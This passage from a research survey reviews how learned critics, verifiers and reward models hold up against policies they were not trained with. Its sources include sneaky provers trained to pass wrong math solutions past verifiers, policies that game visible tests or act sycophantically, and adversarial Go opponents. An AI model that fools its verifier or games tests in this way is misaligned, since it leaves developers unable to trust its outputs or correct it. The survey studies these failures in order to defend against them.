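This is strong evidence that the form of the game matters, on tasks where a sound rule is easy to state. Anil and colleagues add that the verifier may still accept some false proofs that are hard to find.

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses learning theory to study sound verifiers, which for most problems accept no false solution but may reject some correct ones. The training problems must resemble the later problems, but the false solutions can come from any source. In the stricter version, the verifier must reject a solution at the first step that departs from a gold-standard solution.

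### Small verifiers for school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Their prover writes solutions to school math problems in one of two roles. Training rewards it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The paper defines soundness only against provers of the same model class, not against every possible text.

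Each round runs as follows.

1. The verifier trains on solutions from the initial prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each.
2. The training program freezes the verifier.
3. The prover trains against it in both roles.
4. The next round starts again from the same initial models, so only the verifier's training data has changed.

The equal numbers in step 1 mean that knowing which prover wrote a solution doesn't reveal whether it is correct.

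Sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool the later verifiers. This result is hard to interpret on its own because the sneaky and helpful provers shared weights, so learning to be helpful may have interfered with learning to be sneaky. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one. They trained these provers with three rewards and used them to attack the verifiers from five rounds.

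The fresh provers tested the verifiers on policies they had never faced. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted all the fresh provers for 8,000 training steps in every round after round 0. Verifiers with a thousandth stayed exploitable by two of the three kinds of prover until round 4.

But the threshold for a successful attack was high. For two of the rewards, the prover had to write wrong solutions 95% of the time, and those solutions had to score as well on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. A prover that fooled the verifier on a third of the problems would probably have counted as a failure. The flaws in sneaky solutions also became subtler over the rounds, so the mistakes a verifier from a late round still makes may be harder for anyone else to notice.

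Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a similar model can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Poor training settings could also explain either result.

Kirchner and colleagues say that their attacks were far from complete and that they know of no simple way to check robustness against all sneaky provers in the model family. The models come from the GPT-4 family, so the study is now mainly useful for its method.

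### Separating the answer from the explanation

Prover-verifier training made solutions easier to check but lowered their accuracy to about 60%, compared with 80% for a prover trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, February 2026) divides the prover's work between two models. A solver trains for correctness and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it, keeping the same answer. A sneaky translator, which receives the true answer, writes convincing solutions that end in a different one.

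Kim and Lee prove that, if the verifier commits first, the game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier is complete and sound. Soundness follows because a perfect classifier would have zero loss, so a verifier that commits first must also have zero loss at equilibrium. If it accepted even one wrong solution, the sneaky translator could submit that solution and raise the loss above zero. The conclusion covers every possible text only because the proof lets the sneaky translator choose any of them. In a real run, the sneaky translator tries only a tiny fraction.

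On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained the older way. The sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier became more robust. This is much weaker evidence than Kirchner and colleagues got from fresh provers, because it comes from the training game itself. Kim and Lee also didn't test their method with human readers.

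### Verifiers that ask questions

Some protocols let the verifier question the prover over several rounds. *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives the standard bound that if a false claim survives each round with probability at most $q$, it survives $T$ rounds with probability at most $q^{T}$. With $q = ½$ and 12 rounds, that is one in 4,096. According to the same study, such guarantees don't automatically hold for a frozen language model near the limit of its competence. A model that lacks the knowledge to recognise an error in the first round may well still lack it in later rounds.

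The measured rates are much higher than one in 4,096. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions over up to 12 rounds. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, did not know about the deception. It accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, and 9.1% when the prover also knew that the verifier was a smaller model. The study notes that testing two deceptive strategies can't establish a bound that holds for every prover.

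### Reward models trained on their own mistakes

Few tasks have an answer key, so developers have also tried to harden ordinary reward models. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find bad answers that a reward model overrates. The policy found such answers for three leading reward models, and human judges confirmed the error in 79% to 100% of the sampled pairs. The researchers then added about 1,000 such answers, marked as rejected, to a reward model's training data and retrained the model from scratch.

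After two rounds, the same search no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the hardened reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary one. In a simulated setting with a known true reward, the best result rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that reward hacking began later. The whole process took three times as much computing time as ordinary training.

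The search relied on disagreement between two reward models, so it would miss any bad answer that both overrated. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the examples. Both limits suggest that the reward model had learned to recognize one family of mistakes.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) measured how far such protection extends by training reward models against some types of manipulation and testing them on others. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. For the first three types, an attempt succeeded if a rejected answer came to outscore the preferred one. For inserted sentences, it succeeded if an irrelevant sentence raised an answer's score.

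| Trained against | Simple edits | Guided word swaps | Natural-sounding word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Guided word swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Several types combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

None of the reward models was trained against natural-sounding word swaps, and this attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time. Training did raise the average number of edits the attack needed, from 49 for the ordinary reward model to 83 for the combined one. Protection against the other types of attack carried over unevenly, and no training method made a model fully robust even to the attacks it was trained on.

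The combined training still helped with ordinary use. An AI judge preferred answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the hardened reward model in 46.1% of comparisons, and from one trained with the ordinary reward model in 39.9%. Policies trained with the hardened model also stayed closer to their starting point. A reward model can therefore become better for training policies while remaining easy to fool deliberately.

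### A frozen auditor for a new policy

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case where developers co-train a critic with one policy and then reuse it on another. Beigi and colleagues train a "hacker" policy to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught by an auditor. They train the auditor alongside it to detect the hacker's answers from the reward model's internal activations, using a replay pool of answers it had missed. They then freeze the auditor, discard the hacker and train a new policy, reducing the reward for any answer the auditor flags as suspicious.

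The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing a program's visible tests without solving the task.

| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
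| Frozen auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The frozen auditor did best on both, and the policy's helpfulness hardly fell. The auditor also did better than retraining the reward model on the same hacker's answers, so the gain doesn't come only from the extra data. Still, the policy gamed tests nearly five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

Beigi and colleagues argue that an auditor trained against a determined hacker can withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training. Their results fit this claim, but the new policy was closely related to the hacker, since it started from the same model and optimised the same reward model.

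In their tests on other kinds of hacking, an auditor trained on sycophancy detected overlong answers fairly well, and vice versa, with ranking scores of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. Detection was weaker when the auditor was trained on gaming and tested on another kind of hacking, or the reverse, with scores between 0.55 and 0.62.

### Go programs against new opponents

Researchers have also run several rounds of attack and defence in the board game Go. Although Go programs are players rather than critics, the test has the same form. Researchers freeze an adversarially trained program, then train a new opponent against it. The rules of Go determine who won, so the labels are not in doubt.

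*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced opponents that defeat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by steering it into a type of position that it misjudges. One opponent won 97% of its games, though amateurs can beat it. In response, KataGo's developers added positions of this type to its training.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and the other replaced the program's network with a different design, a vision transformer. The table gives the share of games the attacker won.

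| Defence | Known opponents | Newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% |
| New network design | 2.5% | 78% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the programs searched to different depths before each move. In each row, the defence held against existing opponents but failed against a new one trained to beat it. The new opponent in the first row needed 8% of the computing power that went into the defence, and the one in the second row needed less than 5% of what went into the defended program.

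After nine rounds, the defended program had beaten every earlier opponent but was still not robust in general. The new opponent in the second row found another variant of the same weakness, even though it had never trained against the program's intermediate versions. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, so the program had apparently learned defences against particular examples instead of the general rule.

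The defences did make the program harder to attack. The new opponent in the second row won 81% of games when the program examined 512 continuations per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The last opponent from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 continuations. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large and varied enough set of attacks might eventually work, but producing the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

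### What a failed search for exploits supports

A single exploit disproves a critic's soundness, but a search can easily miss one, so failing to find any is much weaker evidence that the critic is sound. Suppose that one in a million of a policy's outputs is wrong and would fool the critic. A search that samples 10,000 outputs has only about a 1% chance of including such an output. Training a policy to find exploits is far more efficient than sampling at random, but nobody can say how much more efficient it is for an exploit that it missed.

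A failed attempt to fool a critic therefore supports a claim only about the search method and budget used. Kirchner and colleagues can claim that three kinds of sneaky prover, all starting from one model, did not reach a stated threshold against their larger verifiers within 8,000 steps. Bukharin and colleagues can claim that one search method stopped working against their reward model after two rounds. Neither result rules out success by a different method or a longer run. Tamber and colleagues found that with smaller attack budgets, their reward models could seem much more robust than they were.

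The claim should also state the critic's own resources, since the same Go program lost most of its games or hardly any, depending on how far it searched. With these details, a failed attack can still be useful to developers. If a verifier has withstood 8,000 steps of deliberate attack, developers have some reason to trust it with a related policy that trains for 500 steps on another reward, but much less reason to make it the only reward in a run of 50,000 steps.

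## How to measure a critic on policies it has not faced

A critic can do well on held-out data from its own training source but be of little use with other policies. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), researchers trained some judges on answers from Qwen3-1.7B, the policy they wanted to improve, and others on answers from a stronger Qwen model or a weaker Llama model. Every judge improved on validation data from its own source, but the judges trained on other models' answers brought no gains on the final tasks. Developers therefore need to test a critic on policies outside its training. They can have it score existing policies' outputs, or train a new policy against it and examine the results.

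### The critic-by-policy table

Scoring existing outputs works best with several independently trained critic-policy pairs.

1. Train each pair with the same procedure but a different random seed.
2. Have every final policy answer the same new prompts.
3. Label every answer as right or wrong, using an answer key, a program's tests or expert judges.
4. Have every critic score every answer, including those from policies it never trained with.

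The results form a table with a row for each critic and a column for each policy. The diagonal cells give each critic's accuracy on the policy it was trained against, and the other cells give its accuracy on the other critics' policies. Olsson and colleagues' tournament of discriminators and generators had this form, but its labels recorded where an output came from rather than whether it was true. Each label belongs to an output, so every critic can be tested on the same labels. With ten critics, ten policies and 400 answers from each policy, 4,000 labels are enough to fill all 100 cells.

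Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used the same design for pairs of game-playing agents. They trained two agents together, repeated the training with new seeds, and then matched agents from different runs. If $\bar D$ is the average reward of agents that trained together and $\bar O$ the average for swapped agents, the proportional loss is

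$$R_{-} = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

This effect is called joint-policy correlation. The table gives the two agents' total reward in three simple games. In laser tag, agents score by tagging each other. In gathering, they collect apples, and in pathfinding, each has to reach its own destination.

| Game | Trained together | Swapped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
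| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

The swapped agents had trained under the same conditions except for the random seed, yet in laser tag they lost a third to almost three-quarters of their reward. The loss was close to zero in the other two games, probably because agents in those games don't need to adapt to their partners. When Lanctot and colleagues trained agents against a mixture of earlier opponents, the loss on the largest laser-tag map fell from 72% to 15%. Reward for agents trained together fell only slightly, from 20.15 to 18.72.

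### An example with three pairs

Suppose three critics have the following accuracies, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in every cell.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Critic B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Critic C | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The co-trained pairs average 0.897 and the swapped pairs 0.72, so Lanctot and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 20%. This understates the damage, because a critic that guesses would still score 0.5. Skill above chance falls from 0.397 to 0.22:

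$$\frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D - 0.5} = \frac{0.897 - 0.72}{0.897 - 0.5} \approx 45\%$$

The chance level is 0.5 only because each cell has equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Without that balance, a critic that accepted every answer would be 90% accurate on a policy that was right 90% of the time. For critics that rank pairs of answers, Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a correct ranking, so a critic that gives every answer the same score gets exactly 0.5.

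Some policies are harder to judge than others, and some critics are better overall. If these effects simply add up, they don't bias the comparison of averages, because every critic and every policy contributes equally to both averages. They can bias the result of a single swap. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports results for reward models that judge from recordings, where the policies differ in how they collect the recordings. A reward model trained on recordings from an "iterative" policy agreed with the reference preferences 70.1% of the time on that policy's recordings and 67.3% on those from a "heuristic" policy. The model trained on heuristic recordings also did better on the iterative ones, at 68.9% against 68.0%. Iterative recordings therefore seem to be easier to judge, which may partly explain the first model's drop. On average, the two models did about 0.9 points worse on the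 other policy's recordings than on their own. That difference could be chance, since only one model was trained on each policy's recordings.

### Relatives, scales and false approvals

The best results in the table aren't always on the diagonal. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 language models from seven families, none specially trained as verifiers, on nine benchmarks with known answers. Checking their own solutions brought the smallest gains, and checking solutions from other families brought the largest. The more a solver's answers resembled the verifier's own, the more often the verifier accepted wrong ones.

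Co-training and shared ancestry may have opposite effects. A critic that starts as a copy of its policy has trained on that policy's errors but may also share the misconceptions behind them. If every critic in the table starts from its partner's base model, the diagonal mixes the two effects. Developers can separate them by including some pairs whose critic and policy come from different families, and some swapped pairs that share a base model.

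Lu and colleagues also show why one accuracy figure per cell is not enough. They define verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all the solver's answers that are right. This is the improvement from resampling until the verifier accepts an answer, with no limit on attempts. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time. One verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, while another accepts 75% and 7.5%. Both verifiers are 82% accurate, but 82% of the first one's accepted answers are right, compared with 94% of the second's, so their gains are 22 and 34 points. Both acceptance rates are therefore worth recording in every cell.

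Some critics have no natural measure of accuracy because their scores have no fixed scale. Examples are the critics in Wasserstein GANs, which estimate a distance between real and generated pictures. *Orthogonal Wasserstein GANs* (Müller, Klein and Weinmann, 2019) tabulates results for such critics using the gap between a critic's average score on unseen real pictures and its average score on another model's generated pictures. It subtracts the critic's gap on its own training data from this gap, then divides by the training gap to remove the scale. If the gap was 2.0 in training and is 1.5 on a new generator, the result is −0.25. A positive result may only mean that the new generator is worse than the old one and its pictures are easier to detect, so a fair comparison tests critics on the same generator.

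### How many outputs and how many policies

With 400 independent outputs in a cell, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 0.72 is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.72\times 0.28}{400}} \approx 0.04$$

The margin is wider if the outputs are not independent. If the 400 outputs are eight answers to each of 50 prompts, and the critic always judges all eight alike, they provide only as much information as 50 independent outputs, and the margin is 0.12. Measuring how often a monitor catches rare failures requires a different sample, because if 1% of a policy's outputs are bad, 400 random outputs contain only about four of them.

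Testing a critic on more outputs from each policy gives a more precise estimate of its accuracy on those policies, but adds little information about its accuracy on others. If a critic's true accuracy varies across policies with a standard deviation of 0.08, and developers test it on ten policies with 400 outputs each, the standard error of its average accuracy is about 0.026. Using a hundred times as many outputs per policy would lower this only to 0.025, while using four times as many policies would lower it to 0.013.

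A critic that passes every test on a small sample of policies may still fail on many others. Suppose developers set a minimum accuracy, draw ten policies independently from the population they care about, and find that the critic meets the minimum on all ten. If the critic fails on a fraction $f$ of that population, the chance of ten passes is $(1-f)^{10}$. This chance is 5% when $f$ is 26%, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could be as high as 26%. Lowering this upper bound below 5% would take 59 policies without a failure. One failure among ten would raise it to 39%.

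Real policies are seldom independent draws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or architecture, or were similar in size. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, so policies may become less independent as models improve.

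If ten test policies come from two families, and a critic always passes or fails on a whole family together, ten passes count as only two. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 78%. Real families are less uniform, so the right limit lies between 26% and 78%. Developers will usually learn more from adding one policy from a new family than from adding several from a family they have already tested.

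### Training a fresh policy on the frozen critic

A critic-by-policy table can't show how accurate a critic stays when a policy optimises against it, so developers need a second test. They freeze the critic and train a fresh policy with the critic's score as the only reward, as researchers do when testing imitation rewards. For every sample, they also log the critic's score and the true label, which they keep out of training, and compare the two throughout the run.

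Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of this test on nine video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They first trained agents and reward models together, using preferences between short clips of play. Most of these preferences came from a program with access to the game's score. The researchers then froze the reward model from each game's best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

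New agents trained against finished, frozen reward models did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained jointly with their reward models. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. They found loopholes in the reward model, and the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. In joint training, new labels had corrected such loopholes as they appeared. The frozen reward models did not fail this way in the other six games, so testing only one or two games could easily have given the wrong impression.

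Benchmark accuracy is a poor substitute for this test, as Malik and colleagues' results suggested. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much worse than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set at predicting which reward model would train the better policy.

Three measurements from the log are useful: ranking accuracy, calibration (whether stated probabilities match actual frequencies), and the gap between score and truth (the average score minus the share of correct answers). They can give conflicting results.

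If a policy is right 60% of the time, a critic that gives every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated and has no gap between its average score and the policy's accuracy, but it can't rank the answers. A critic that gives every right answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.8 ranks them perfectly, but if half the answers are right, its average score is 0.35 too high. The gap is most informative when tracked over time, because a widening gap is the usual sign of reward hacking. Bradley-Terry scores are not probabilities, so developers who use them can only check whether the scores and the actual accuracy move in the same direction.

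The log needs enough samples at each point. With 256 independent samples per step, the share of right answers has a margin of error of about 0.06, which averaging over ten steps reduces to about 0.02. FuturixAI's *Calibrated Decision Rewards* logged whether each of its 25,600 samples was correct. It also evaluated one checkpoint twice on the same test and got 73.9% and 74.85%, so a one-point difference between final policies may be due to chance.

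Each training run also produces only one policy, so the test needs several runs, preferably with different starting models and at least as much optimisation as the critic will face in use. Comparison runs help interpret the results. A policy trained on the true labels shows how much improvement was possible, and one trained on random rewards shows how much would have happened anyway. Anil and colleagues' attacks on frozen verifiers are a harsher version of the test, since they targeted false approvals directly.

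### Matching the test to the policy

The right test depends on which kind of unseen policy the critic will judge.

| Unseen policy | Suitable test | What to keep out of the critic's training |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint of the same run | Score saved checkpoints with saved critics | Everything after the critic was frozen |
| Separate policy from the same starting model | Critic-by-policy table | Whole training runs |
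| Policy from another family, or a more capable one | Critic-by-policy table with several families | Whole model families |
| Policy trained to score well with the critic | Train fresh policies on the frozen critic | The fresh policies' outputs |

If a later checkpoint kept training on the frozen critic's scores, it also belongs in the last row. A table of checkpoints from one run can show whether a critic has forgotten early outputs, but it counts as a single run, however many checkpoints it includes.

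The people or programs that supply truth labels may, like the critic, miss the errors of more capable policies. Developers can use tasks where correct labels don't depend on the labeller's ability, such as proofs that a computer can check. They can also arrange the table's columns from the weakest policy to the strongest. If accuracy falls steadily as the policies get stronger, they have reason to expect lower accuracy on a policy stronger than any in the table. A flat trend wouldn't guarantee that the critic will stay accurate on a stronger policy.

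### A fresh critic when labels are scarce

Labeling samples by their source takes no extra work, so developers can always train a fresh discriminator on the new policy. Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, used an "independent critic" of this kind to evaluate image generators. They trained it to separate a generator's pictures from validation photographs and never let the generator learn from its scores. Among three generators trained without a GAN, the critic correctly rated the deepest network's pictures closest to real ones.

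They also applied this critic to training and test photographs, and found the generated pictures closer to the training set, a sign of overfitting. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020) objects that the critic had trained on neither set, which makes any bias in the comparison hard to work out. It proposes estimating the distance separately for each set. Developers should likewise train a fresh critic on the policy it will measure, then score it on held-out outputs. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) shows why the outputs should be held out. When large critics trained on only 1,000 handwritten digits, their results on training and validation pictures diverged, so the distance they reported was no longer accurate.

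Comparing the old critic with one trained against the new policy shows how much detectable difference the old critic misses. In the three-answer example, the ideal critic trained against policy P tells policy Q's outputs from the reference with 60% accuracy, and an ideal critic trained against Q reaches 80%. The 20-point gap is evidence that the old critic is out of date as a discriminator. If both were near 50%, Q might match the reference, or critics of that design might be unable to detect the difference.

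A critic that is better at detecting a policy's outputs is not necessarily better at judging their quality. A fresh ideal critic detects policy R's outputs 60% of the time, compared with 41% for P's critic, but the fresh critic ranks good answers last, as explained earlier. P's critic is therefore the better choice for selecting among R's answers.

Disagreement between language models is another signal of correctness that needs no labels, but its reliability also depends on which models are paired. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports one set of results in which a second model's uncertainty separated OLMo-7B's right answers from its wrong ones with ranking scores of 0.81 to 0.88. For the more accurate Qwen-7B, the scores were only 0.63 and 0.67, while Qwen-7B's own uncertainty scored 0.82.

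Even a few truth labels help if developers spend them where the old and fresh critics disagree. When two critics give yes-or-no verdicts, the difference in their accuracy depends entirely on those outputs. Suppose they disagree on 800 of 10,000 outputs, and experts label 200 of the 800 at random. If the fresh critic is right on 140 and the old one on 60, the fresh critic's overall accuracy is higher by

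$$0.08 \times (0.70 - 0.30) = 0.032$$

or 3.2 percentage points, with a margin of about 1 point. Among 200 outputs drawn at random from the full 10,000, only about 16 would have been disagreements. The method doesn't give either critic's actual accuracy, because both may be wrong where they agree, so developers also need labels on a random sample of those outputs.
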